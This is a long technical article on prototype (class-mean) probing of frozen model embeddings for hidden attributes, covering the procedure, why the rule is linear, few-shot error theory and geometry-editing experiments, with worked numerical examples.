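# Prototype-based probing of embedding spaces: testing for a hidden attribute with class means from a few labelled examples

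## How the test works

Prototype-based probing tests whether the internal vectors of a trained machine-learning model encode a particular yes-or-no property. A researcher averages the vectors of a few examples that have the property, averages the vectors of a few that lack it, and checks whether the vectors of new examples are closer to the average for their own group. The method grew out of few-shot classification, which is the task of recognising categories from a handful of labelled examples. Researchers have since applied it to models of images, sound and text.

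The test uses an input's embedding, which is the vector a neural network computes from that input at a chosen layer. Work on language models usually calls this vector an activation. The model is frozen, so its weights don't change during the test. The test checks for a hidden attribute, which is a fact about the input or the model's state that nobody asked the model to report.

A face recognition encoder, for example, turns a photograph into a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it to place photographs of the same person close together and those of different people far apart. The training labels identify the person but don't record glasses. Because people take their glasses off, information about glasses ought to make it harder to match photographs of the same person. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, could still predict glasses from the embeddings of two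 widely used encoders. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on wearers and non-wearers, was 97.3% for FaceNet and 90.6% for ArcFace. They used a neural network trained on roughly 70% of a collection of more than 200,000 photographs. A prototype test on the same encoders might use ten photographs, five with glasses and five without.

### The procedure

*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) describes the standard few-shot format as N-way, k-shot classification, with N classes and k labelled examples of each. A test for a yes-or-no attribute is two-way. In *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes* (2020), Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues built two-way tests from photographs of celebrities, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They used eyeglasses to illustrate the task.

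1. Choose a layer of the frozen model, and a pooling rule that reduces whatever the model produces at that layer to one vector per input.
2. Draw a support set, the few labelled examples that will define the two classes. A 5-shot test uses five examples with the attribute and five without.
3. Average the support embeddings of each class. The two means are the prototypes, written p₊ and p₋ below.
4. Draw a query set of other labelled examples, and assign each one to the nearer prototype.
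5. Repeat with fresh draws. One draw of a support set and a query set, scored once, is an episode.
6. Report the mean share of correct assignments, the prototype accuracy, against the 50% that guessing would score on balanced classes.

A face encoder produces a single vector per photograph, so the pooling rule needs little thought. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the choice among them can determine the result. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements, using the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. When they used the last word instead, the most prominent differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether true or false. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality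 in Neural Language Models*, also used the closing punctuation mark by default. When they knew which words made a sentence ungrammatical, they also tested the average activation over those words.

The same problem is worse for audio. One kind of audio encoder turns a ten-second clip into a grid of 64 by 8 vectors, which is usually pooled into one vector. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* (2025), a comparison of probing methods for audio, attributes the loss of quiet or brief sounds to this pooling. A low score can therefore result from the pooling rule even when the attribute is clearly represented somewhere in the grid.

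The query examples must be different from the support examples because each support example pulls its class mean towards itself. In a 1-shot test, each support example is its class's prototype, so scoring the support examples would give 100% accuracy for any attribute, even one assigned at random.

Repeating the test with different random examples guards against lucky and unlucky draws. As Ren and colleagues point out, a small support set can be ambiguous, since a smiling face with glasses is a positive example of both smiling and wearing glasses. If all five positives for glasses happen to smile, their mean reflects both attributes. Few-shot researchers commonly score between several hundred and 10,000 episodes. Li and Kim drew 100 random fitting sets of 1,600 sentences each, which is far more examples than a few-shot test uses, but the arithmetic is the same.

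### A worked example

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the two positive support examples have embeddings (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the two negative ones (0, 0) and (0, 2). The prototypes are then

p₊ = (3, 1) and p₋ = (0, 1).

A query has the embedding (2, 5). Its squared distance to the positive prototype p₊ is (2 − 3)² + (5 − 1)² = 17, and its squared distance to the negative prototype p₋ is (2 − 0)² + (5 − 1)² = 20. The query is nearer p₊, so the test labels it positive.

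The support example closest to this query is the negative one at (0, 2), at a squared distance of 13. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest example, would have classified the query as negative, so averaging the examples first can change the result. The result also depends on the distance measure. Cosine similarity, which compares directions from the origin, would have favoured the negative prototype here.

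### Why the rule is linear

In the example the second coordinate made no difference. Both prototypes have the value 1 there, so the query's height of 5 added the same 16 to each squared distance. The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. For a query x, subtract the squared distance to the positive prototype from the squared distance to the negative one:

‖x − p₋‖² − ‖x − p₊‖² = 2(p₊ − p₋)·x − (‖p₊‖² − ‖p₋‖²)

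The term ‖x‖² appears in both distances and cancels. What remains factors into

2(p₊ − p₋)·(x − m), where m = (p₊ + p₋)/2.

The query is nearer p₊ exactly when this quantity is positive. The rule is therefore a linear classifier with weight vector w = p₊ − p₋, and its boundary is the flat surface through the midpoint m, perpendicular to the line joining the prototypes. In the example, w = (3, 0) and m = (1.5, 1), so the boundary is where the first coordinate equals 1.5. The query's score is 2 × 3 × (2 − 1.5) = 3, the difference between the squared distances 20 and 17.

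*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) gives the version for any number of classes. Each class k with mean c_k gets the linear score 2c_k·x − ‖c_k‖², and the test picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, subtracting one score from the other gives the formula above.

The vector p₊ − p₋ is the difference-in-means direction. Marks and Tegmark score each activation by its position along this direction and call the method mass-mean probing. Their threshold can differ from that of the nearest-prototype rule, because they subtract the mean of the whole dataset from every activation and place the boundary at zero. If the dataset holds equal numbers of both classes, its mean is the midpoint between the class means and the two rules agree. If it holds three negatives for every positive, with the class means of the example, the overall mean moves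 to (0.75, 1) and the boundary moves with it. A query at (1, 1) is then positive under mass-mean probing but negative under the nearest-prototype rule. Li and Kim instead subtract a separate mean for each token, so that the token's identity does not drive the result. Because of these differences, accuracies are not always comparable between papers, even when the papers use the same direction.

### From nearest centroid to frozen encoders

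The rule is much older than the models. Statisticians call it the nearest centroid classifier, "centroid" being another word for mean. When it is applied to documents represented by weighted word counts, it is called the Rocchio classifier. Medical researchers have used an extended version to classify tumours.

Snell and colleagues built the rule into the training of a neural network. In each training episode, their program drew some classes, averaged the support embeddings of each, and adjusted the encoder's weights to move the query embeddings towards their own class's mean and away from the others. They started from the idea that an embedding exists "in which points cluster around a single prototype representation for each class", and they used training to find it.

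Two years later, Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) dropped the episodic training in *SimpleShot*. They trained ordinary image classifiers, discarded the final layer, and applied the nearest-centroid rule to categories absent from the training data. On miniImageNet, a standard few-shot benchmark, with five examples of each of five new categories, a wide residual network used this way scored 79.0%, slightly below the 80.0% of a prototypical network with the same architecture. More recently, *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) measured the geometry of class prototypes in 36 pretrained vision, audio and language models.

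Developers train a prototypical network to gather examples around class means, so high accuracy mostly confirms that the training worked. If an encoder had no such training, high accuracy reveals something new about its embeddings. Testing for a hidden attribute goes a step further than Wang and colleagues did, because a face encoder is trained to tell people apart, while an attribute such as glasses is one that different people share.

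Recent audio research uses the similar name "prototypical probes" for a different method. *Unmute the Patch Tokens* describes a version in which gradient descent sets both the prototypes and a final linear layer. The probe converts each prototype to a vector of plus and minus ones, compares it by cosine similarity with every vector in the audio grid, and keeps the highest similarity. The linear layer turns these similarities into class scores. The prototypes are not class means, and they are tied to particular classes only through the linear layer. The paper gives twenty prototypes per class as a typical number, which at 768 coordinates each makes 15,360 learned values per class, not counting the linear layer. A high score from such a probe shows that the classes can be extracted with training, but it is weaker evidence about the geometry of the embeddings than a high score from two plain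 averages.

### Why not fit a linear probe?

The usual alternative is a linear probe, typically logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls logistic regression a statistics-based probe and mass-mean probing a geometry-oriented one, because mass-mean probing bases its direction on an assumption about how the two classes are arranged in space.

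Scarce labels are the main practical reason to prefer class means. With ten labelled photographs and an encoder that outputs 512 coordinates, infinitely many flat boundaries will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The boundary that logistic regression finds depends on its regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength the researcher has to choose. The prototype rule has no such setting. The two class means determine its direction and threshold without any search, which is why Marks and Tegmark describe mass-mean probing as "optimization-free".

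A simple probe's results are also easier to interpret. A flexible probe can extract an attribute even when it is encoded in a complicated way, so its success is weaker evidence that the attribute is easily accessible in the model's embeddings. Li and Kim chose mass-mean probing for this reason, to see whether even a simple classifier could detect grammaticality.

The test can still be tuned through the choice of layer, pooling rule and distance. For example, a researcher who tries forty layers and reports the best query score has tuned it.

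Class means are not chosen for their accuracy. *RepICL* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a nearest-class-mean classifier with logistic regression on 1,218 pairings of a frozen encoder with a dataset, running 1,000 episodes per pairing. Both methods received the same 25 labelled examples, five from each of five classes. Logistic regression was more accurate in all 12 settings of the benchmark, by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. The gap may differ for a yes-or-no attribute, since these were five-class problems, but the result shows that class means can't be assumed to be more accurate when labels are few.

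### Four meanings of "encoded"

Researchers use "encodes" in at least four senses when they say that a face encoder encodes glasses or that a language model encodes truth.

In the most permissive sense, an attribute is *recoverable by some reader*, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, can work it out from the embedding of a new input. The neural network that Terhörst and colleagues trained is one such reader. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) instead used a system that turned embeddings back into pictures of faces. An image model then compared these pictures with the originals on seven yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses. The pictures agreed with the originals on 76–83% of the attributes, compared with 58–63% for pairs of unrelated faces.

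If one classifier fails to detect an attribute, that doesn't prove the attribute is absent from the embedding. As Terhörst and colleagues note, the pattern may be too complex for the classifier, or there may be too little training data. For the same reason, *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to remove attributes from face embeddings, uses the strongest of four families of classifier to decide whether an attribute leaks.

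*Readable by a linear rule* is a stricter condition, which requires a single flat boundary to separate the embeddings with the attribute from those without it. An attribute can be recoverable without meeting this condition. For example, if the negatives sit in a small disc and the positives form a ring around it, distance from the centre separates them perfectly, but no straight line does. In practice, Öztürk and colleagues warn, methods that erase the directions a linear classifier relies on protect only against linear classifiers.

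An attribute is *clustered around class means* if new examples lie nearer the mean of their own class than the mean of the other. Prototype accuracy measures how often they do. The clusters need not be tight, because under squared Euclidean distance only an example's position along the line joining the two means affects its classification. The query at (2, 5), for example, was assigned to the positive prototype even though it was more than four units away. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports hints of such clustering in five face encoders. For most of 40 attributes, the distances between photographs of different people were distributed differently when the two people shared the attribute. However, a statistical test on many pairs can detect a difference too small to classify a single photograph.

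Because the nearest-prototype rule is linear, a score reliably above 50% shows that a linear rule can detect the attribute, or something that accompanies it in the examples, with at least that accuracy. A score near 50% does not rule out a more accurate linear rule. For example, suppose the positives are spread evenly along the line y = x + 1 and the negatives along y = x − 1, both from x = −10 to x = 10. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the prototype rule labels every point above y = 0 positive and gets 55% right, while the linear rule "y is greater than x" gets 100% right.

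The effect is milder with real embeddings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 36.3% of queries were at least as close to another class's mean as to their own. Logistic regression classified about a quarter of these correctly, and it misclassified only 7% of the queries that the class means had got right.

The remaining meaning is *used by the model*, which means that the attribute's presence in the embedding affects the model's output. Prototype accuracy cannot show this, because the test measures embeddings without changing them. Marks and Tegmark did change a model's activations, shifting them along the directions found by logistic-regression and mass-mean probes. The two probes had very similar accuracies on a set of true and false translations, but in most comparisons, shifting along the mass-mean direction did more to flip the model's answers from false to true or from true to false.

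## Theory: what determines the accuracy

The nearest-prototype rule represents each class by its mean and ignores how the class spreads around it. Its accuracy depends on the distance between the two class means, the size of the spread around each mean, and above all the direction of that spread. A formula from neuroscience predicts the error rate from these quantities. The same mathematics explains why the prototype rule can score close to 50% when another linear rule classifies every point correctly, as in the earlier example of two parallel lines.

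### Why the mean is the right summary

Suppose a class has n support embeddings s₁, …, sₙ with mean s̄, and a researcher wants the single point c with the smallest total squared distance to them. For any choice of c,

Σ‖sᵢ − c‖² = Σ‖sᵢ − s̄‖² + n‖s̄ − c‖².

The first term on the right doesn't involve c, and the second is zero only when c is the mean. In the earlier worked case, the positive examples are (2, 1) and (4, 1). Their mean, (3, 1), gives a total squared distance of 2, while using (2, 1) as the summary gives 4.

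As Snell and colleagues point out, the mean is also the best summary under every Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared Euclidean distance. To build one, choose a smooth, strictly convex function φ and set

d(z, c) = φ(z) − φ(c) − (z − c)·∇φ(c).

The Bregman divergence d(z, c) is the height of φ at z above the flat surface that touches φ at c. Choosing φ(z) = ‖z‖² gives ‖z − c‖². The identity above still holds for other choices of φ. The average divergence from the examples to c exceeds their average divergence to their mean s̄ by d(s̄, c), which is never negative, so the mean minimises the average divergence. Squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of the spread along it, is also a Bregman divergence. Cosine distance is not, so this argument does not justify averaging embeddings before comparing them by cosine.

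The best summary of the support examples gives the best classifier for new ones only if the classes have a suitable shape. Each Bregman divergence corresponds to a family of probability distributions, and squared Euclidean distance corresponds to round Gaussian clouds. Huang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciliation of Pre-trained Models and Prototypical Neural Networks*, likewise concluded that, for labelling names in text, using a mean with squared Euclidean distance amounts to modelling each class as a Gaussian with constant spread. If both classes are round Gaussian clouds of the same width, and equally common, then no rule beats assigning a query to the nearer true mean. The density of each cloud falls off at the same rate with distance from its centre, so the nearer centre is always the more probable source.

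*Knowledge Fermentation* (2026) proves that when the two classes' clouds of embeddings are stretched in the same way, the best rule is to whiten the space and then choose the nearest class mean. Whitening rescales the space so that the within-class variation is equal in every direction. If the two clouds have different shapes, the best boundary between them is generally curved.

Measurements on one kind of encoder suggest that equal, round clouds describe real embeddings poorly. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) computed the condition number of the within-class variation (the ratio of the variance in the widest direction to that in the narrowest) for frozen protein encoders. It differed between encoders by about five orders of magnitude. Even a single stretched shape shared by all classes could be too coarse, because local structure differed between regions of the space.

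Using one mean per class also assumes that each class forms a single cluster. The positives for "wears glasses" may instead form separate clusters for sunglasses and reading glasses, with a mean that lies between them and resembles neither. Snell and colleagues considered using several prototypes per class, but existing versions needed a separate step to divide each class into clusters, and five examples give little data for that step.

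None of these assumptions is necessary for high accuracy. The rule can still be accurate on stretched, lopsided or clumpy classes if their variation is mostly in directions that have little effect on which class mean is nearest.

### From geometry to an error rate

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) studies how a brain or a neural network could learn a new kind of object from a few pictures. It models the embeddings of each category as an ellipsoid, with a centre and a width along each axis. Real categories have more complicated shapes, but *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) explains that an ellipsoid is enough here because the boundary depends only on the averages of the support examples, so finer details of shape have little influence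 on it.

The formula follows from expanding the two squared distances. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the true class means and d = μ₊ − μ₋ the gap between them. A positive query is x = μ₊ + e, where e is its deviation from its class mean. The prototypes are also slightly off, with p₊ = μ₊ + δ₊ and p₋ = μ₋ + δ₋, because each averages only n examples. The test labels the query correctly when the following quantity is positive:

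½‖x − p₋‖² − ½‖x − p₊‖² = ½‖d‖² + ½(‖δ₋‖² − ‖δ₊‖²) + d·e − d·δ₋ + e·δ₊ − e·δ₋

Write v₊ for the total variance of the positives, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean, and v₋ for that of the negatives. The squared error of a prototype averages v/n, so the first two terms average ½‖d‖² + (v₋ − v₊)/(2n). The other four average zero and only add scatter. When the classes vary in many directions, the sum of all these terms is close to Gaussian, and the chance that it falls below zero depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation. Sorscher and colleagues call this ratio the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. The error is then

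error = H(SNR),

where H(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. An SNR of 0 gives 50% error, 1 gives 16%, and 2 gives 2.3%.

After dividing everything by v₊, their published equation for positive queries is

SNR = ½ [S + (v₋/v₊ − 1)/n] / √[1/(nD) + O₋/n + O₊].

The equation for negative queries is the same with the classes swapped. It contains four geometric quantities.

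*Signal*, S = ‖d‖²/v₊, is the squared distance between the class means relative to the spread of the class. More examples don't change it.

*Bias*, v₋/v₊ − 1, measures how much the spreads of the two classes differ. It lowers the accuracy on the wider class and raises it on the narrower one, and its effect is proportional to 1/n.

*Dimension*, D, is the effective number of directions in which the class varies. If the variances along the axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². Fifty equal variances give D = 50, while one variance much larger than the others gives D close to 1. D affects the noise from e·δ₊, the chance alignment between the query's deviation and the error in the prototype. Two random deviations are nearly perpendicular when they can point in many directions, so a high D keeps this noise small. The noise also shrinks as 1/n.

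*Signal-noise overlap*, O₊, measures how much of the positive class's variation lies along the line joining the two class means. It equals S multiplied by the share of the class's total variance in that direction. O₋ is the same quantity for the negatives. The negatives' overlap matters only because it makes their prototype inaccurate, so its effect shrinks as 1/n. The effect of the positives' overlap doesn't shrink this way, because new positive queries vary along the line even when the prototypes are exact.

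With unlimited examples, the SNR therefore approaches ½S/√O₊. This leaves a permanent error rate even if some other flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

The benefit of high dimension holds for a fixed total variance. If each extra direction adds variance, v₊ grows, the signal shrinks, and the prototypes need more examples to become stable.

Sorscher and colleagues checked the formula on artificial ellipsoids, on categories new to the image classifier ResNet50, and on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The predicted and measured errors agreed well in each case.

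### A worked example

If two classes have equal total variance and each forms a cloud that is equally wide in 50 directions, the dimension is 50 and 1/50 of each class's variance lies along the line between the means. With a signal of 0.2, the overlap for each class is then 0.2 × 1/50 = 0.004.

If the total variance is 1, a typical embedding is about 1 unit from its own mean, more than twice the distance between the two means (√0.2 ≈ 0.45). Most of this spread doesn't affect accuracy, because only variation along the line joining the means can move an embedding across the boundary. Along that line, the standard deviation is √0.02 ≈ 0.14, and the boundary is 0.22 from each mean. With exact means, the SNR is 0.1/√0.004 ≈ 1.58, which corresponds to 94% accuracy.

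With one example per class, the noise under the square root is 0.02 + 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.028, so the SNR drops to 0.60 and the accuracy to 72%. With five examples per class, the noise is 0.004 + 0.0008 + 0.004 = 0.0088, which gives 86%. The dimension noise then equals the permanent overlap, at 0.004 each. With more than five examples, the overlap is the largest source of noise, and extra examples don't reduce it.

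The published equation keeps only the dominant terms. Kishida, in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, a course project that reviews the derivation, lists the ones it omits. Two come from the random size of the prototype errors, ‖δ₊‖² and ‖δ₋‖², and shrink as 1/n². The other comes from e·δ₋, the chance alignment between a positive query and the error in the negative prototype. It is negligible when the classes vary in unrelated directions, but when they vary in the same directions it is as large as the dimension noise. Restoring all three terms for Gaussian classes that share their fifty directions gives lower accuracies:

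| Shots | Published equation | All terms, same directions of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 65% |
| 5 | 86% | 80% |
| 20 | 92% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 94% | 94% |

Kishida reports that Sorscher and colleagues found the alignment term to be small for real object categories, but it could well be larger for a hidden attribute. Photographs with and without glasses vary in pose, lighting and identity in much the same way, whereas two species of animal may vary differently. The short equation may therefore overestimate the 1-shot score for glasses.

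### How one class can fall below chance

The bias term can be large enough to put the typical negative closer to the wrong prototype. This happens in a 1-shot test if the squared distance between the means stays at 0.2 and the total variance of the negatives at 1, but the variance of the positives is halved to 0.5. A new negative is then at an average squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 from the negative support example, since both deviate from their shared mean, but only 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 from the positive support example.

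If both classes are spherical Gaussians in 50 dimensions, the test classifies about 25% of negatives and 97% of positives correctly. The average of 61% looks like a weak but ordinary result. With three or more shots, the bias no longer outweighs the signal. The test classifies 68% of negatives correctly at five shots, and 94% when the class means are exact.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same asymmetry with real images. In 1-shot tests between two flowers in ResNet50's embeddings, the rule correctly classified 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. The two flowers are comparable categories, but in a test for a hidden attribute, the negative class is often defined only by lacking the attribute. If the attribute is "this sentence is about medicine", the negatives cover every other subject, so their embeddings are likely to be more spread out than those of the positives.

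Averaging more examples is one way to reduce the bias, and reporting accuracy separately for each class at least exposes it. The bias moves the boundary without changing its direction, so it adds the same amount to every query's score within an episode. It therefore does not affect measures that ignore the threshold, such as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative.

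### When several attributes share one space

The four-term formula was built for pairs of object categories. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) presents a theory that is closer to the case of hidden attributes. In this theory, every input has a set of underlying variables, such as the size, position and colour of a shape, and a yes-or-no task divides the space of these variables in two. The same inputs can then be used for many tasks, just as one set of photographs can be used to test for both glasses and smiling. The classifier analysed in the paper uses the difference-in-means direction whenever the labels are balanced.

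They also find that four quantities determine the average error across tasks. The first two are the overall strength of the relation between the variables and the embeddings, and the dimension of the embeddings. The errors due to these two disappear as the number of examples grows. The other two cause errors that more examples don't remove. They are noise along the directions in which the embeddings represent the variables, which has the same role as signal-noise overlap, and overlap between the directions of different variables.

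That last source of error has no separate term in the formula of Sorscher and colleagues, but it matters for attributes. If an encoder represents age along nearly the same direction as glasses, differences in age within each class, though meaningful in themselves, act as noise in a test for glasses and push photographs across the boundary in both directions. The theory assumes Gaussian variables, but its predictions also held for small trained networks and for recordings from macaque visual cortex.

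### A readable attribute with a score of 54%

Signal-noise overlap can hide an attribute almost completely. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and follows the rule

x = y(1, 0) + 10z(1, 1) + 0.1e.

Here y is +1 if the attribute is present and −1 if it is absent, z is a standard Gaussian variable unrelated to the attribute, and e is a pair of independent standard Gaussian variables. For example, z could be the brightness of a photograph. The first coordinate then depends on both the attribute and brightness, while the second depends on brightness but not the attribute.

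The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the nearest-prototype rule checks only whether the first coordinate is positive. That coordinate equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of about 10, so the rule is right with probability 1 − H(0.1), or about 54%. More examples will not improve this accuracy, because it already assumes exact means.

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes brightness and leaves y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. The rule "x₁ − x₂ is positive" therefore makes about one mistake in a trillion queries.

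The prototype rule does not make this subtraction because the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes and so gets no weight, even though it is needed to cancel the noise in the first. Whitening restores the subtraction by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. In this example, the resulting weights are proportional to (100.01, −100), so the classifier uses almost exactly x₁ − x₂. But the researcher must know the covariance, and ten labelled examples are too few to estimate it for an embedding with hundreds of coordinates.

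For the same reason, the prototype rule's weakness is clearest when labels are plentiful. On ResNet50's embeddings, Sorscher and colleagues found that class means were about as accurate as a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest support examples, up to roughly eight examples per class. With more examples, the max-margin classifier was better. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, logistic regression was already ahead at five examples, so the point at which the prototype rule falls behind depends on the setting.

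### Equal means

The class means can also be identical even when the embeddings fully determine the attribute. Suppose embeddings fall equally often at the four points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the attribute is present when the two coordinates have the same sign (the negation of exclusive-or). Both class means are then (0, 0), so a test using the exact means cannot distinguish the classes, but a classifier that multiplies the coordinates identifies every example correctly.

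Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises, than a constant guess if and only if the class means differ. The theorem does not apply to the share of correct answers.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, replacing each prediction in a class with the average prediction for that class can't increase the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean. If the class means are equal, this replacement gives every example the same prediction, so that constant prediction does at least as well as the original predictor.

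For the other half, the logistic loss at the best constant guess falls fastest when the weights move in the direction μ₊ − μ₋. If the means differ, a small step in that direction improves on the constant. The first step of fitting a logistic regression from this starting point therefore follows the same direction as the prototype test. Later steps can differ because the regression adjusts its weights to the spread of the data.

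For prototype probing, the theorem implies that a linear predictor can gain an advantage on average if and only if the true class means differ. The size of the difference is a much less reliable guide to the size of that advantage. In the brightness example, the difference is tiny compared with the spread, yet a linear rule can be nearly perfect.

In the four-corner example, the rule "x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" correctly labels three corners out of four, so its accuracy is 75% even though the class means are equal. It is badly wrong about the fourth corner, which raises its loss. A few-shot prototype test can produce such off-centre boundaries by chance. It averages 62.5% on the four corners with two random examples per class and 52% with five, and the excess over 50% vanishes as the estimated means approach their true values. A few-shot score slightly above chance therefore does not prove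 that the true class means differ.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe further limits of the theorem. They studied LEACE as a privacy tool that edits embeddings to give the two groups of a sensitive attribute equal means, while changing the embeddings as little as possible. After the edit, a linear score can still rank positives above negatives more often than chance, because AUROC isn't a convex loss. The means are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the edit. A prototype test on those data would therefore have two identical prototypes, and the researcher could learn nothing about new data from its failure.

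They also show that equal overall means can hide unequal means within subgroups. Their medical test case used chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the sensitive attribute. In a made-up version, 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, against 20% of those without. On some coordinate, patients with a collapsed lung sit at 2 if they have a tube and at 5 if they don't. Patients without a collapsed lung sit at −3 with a tube and 0 without one. The mean for patients with a tube is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1, and the mean for those without is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. The overall means are equal, but within either diagnosis, patients with a tube sit 3 lower. In the real X-ray embeddings, chest-tube status also remained detectable within each diagnosis after the edit.

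### Guarantees without the Gaussian assumption

The four-term formula is an approximation that can fail if the classes have unusual shapes. Two recent papers prove upper limits on the error that hold for any shape. Both limits depend mainly on the variance of a class along the line between the means, divided by the squared distance between the means. This ratio, written Ṽ below, is closely related to signal-noise overlap. With exact means, the SNR in the formula of Sorscher and colleagues equals 1/(2√Ṽ).

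Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved the earlier result. For two classes and at least ten examples of each, the error of the nearest-prototype rule is at most

14Ṽ + 28.5V/n,

where V is the total within-class variance divided by the squared distance between the means, and both ratios are averages over the two classes. Spread in harmless directions enters only through V, whose contribution fades as examples accumulate.

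Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, reduced the leading coefficient from 14 to 4 and showed that it can't go lower without further assumptions. The coefficient of 4 is simple to derive when the means are exact. The rule then misclassifies a query only if it lies at least half the distance between the means away from its own mean, in the direction of the other. Given the variance in that direction, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of this to 4Ṽ/(1 + 4Ṽ), which is less than 4Ṽ.

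In the worked example with the signal of 0.2, Ṽ is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. With exact means, the limit on the error is 29%, while the Gaussian formula gives an error of 6%. The limit is higher because it holds for distributions of any shape. With only ten examples per class, the correction terms in the 2026 result raise the limit above 100%, because the total variance is large compared with the distance between the means. The limit is then uninformative, although the rule still works reasonably well.

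A guarantee that covers every class shape has to be so conservative because the prototype rule can fail badly on lopsided classes. Suppose 90% of positives have the value −0.1 on a single coordinate and the other 10% have the value 10.9, so that their mean is 1. If the negatives are the mirror image, their mean is −1 and the boundary lies at 0, with 90% of each class on the wrong side. The prototype rule is then only 10% accurate even with exact means, and reversing its answers would give 90%. Something similar could happen in a real encoder if a coordinate responds very strongly to a few examples of an attribute and hardly at all to the rest.

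Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti also tested their limit on frozen image encoders, using pairs of object categories from miniImageNet. The limit followed the measured error closely and fell below 50% at moderate numbers of examples, where the 2025 version was still too loose to be informative. They then trained four kinds of image encoder without labels and tracked both ratios. During 1,000 passes through the data, Ṽ fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.125, while V fell only modestly. The encoders thus became suitable for prototype tests of object categories without gathering each category into a tight cluster.

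The 2026 paper also shows that a small Ṽ limits the overlap between the directions of different attributes in the same encoder. Suppose glasses and smiling are independent, each is present in half the photographs, and the two pairs of class means are equally far apart. If the glasses and smiling directions overlap, smiling moves photographs along the glasses direction and adds to the variance there. The cosine of the angle between the two directions can therefore be at most 2√Ṽ, where Ṽ is the value for glasses. If Ṽ is 1/32, the directions are at least 69° apart.

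## Experiments that alter the geometry of the feature space

According to the theory, the prototype rule makes errors even with perfectly estimated class means if embeddings vary along the line between those means. Comparing encoders isn't enough to establish this, because two encoders that differ in signal-noise overlap usually differ in many other ways. Some researchers have therefore edited embeddings, changing one part of the geometry and keeping the rest fixed. Others have trained small networks on artificial data, where they know which features the network has to compute.

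### Rotating and inflating the classes

In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky edited the embeddings of frozen models. Their main model is DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels that outputs 4,096 coordinates per image. They applied it to ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

They standardised every coordinate, averaged the embeddings of each class, and scaled each average to length 1. An image's score for a class is the dot product of its embedding with that unit vector, and the image is assigned to the class with the highest score. They left each image out of its own class mean before scoring it. With two equally common classes, standardising puts the overall mean at zero, so the two class means are opposite vectors of equal length. The rule then assigns the same classes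 as the nearest-prototype rule on the standardised embeddings.

The rule was right 85.5% of the time on the unedited embeddings, compared with 0.1% for guessing. To find the source of the errors, Avidan and colleagues wrote each embedding as its class mean plus a deviation, x = c + δ, and replaced it with c + Oδ, where O is a random rotation chosen separately for each class. This rotates each class's cloud of embeddings around its mean without changing the mean or the cloud's size and shape. Of the four quantities in Sorscher and colleagues' formula, only the signal-noise overlap changes.

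Accuracy rose to 100% after the rotation. Before it, a typical class's standard deviation in the direction of the class it was most easily confused with was 12% of its total spread. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the figure is about 1/√4,096, or 1.6%, so the rotation reduced the harmful variation roughly eightfold without moving the class means further apart.

These rotations can't improve a classifier in practice, because choosing the right one for an image requires knowing its class. The perfect score is also unsurprising. If clouds and class means pointed in random directions, errors would appear only once the spread of a class reached about 20 times the length of its mean, and the real ratios lie between 0.4 and 4.3. The experiment shows that the unedited embeddings produce errors at these modest spreads because their variation points towards other class means. The amount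 of variation predicts accuracy poorly compared with its direction. Among 89 classes with nearly the same spread, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%.

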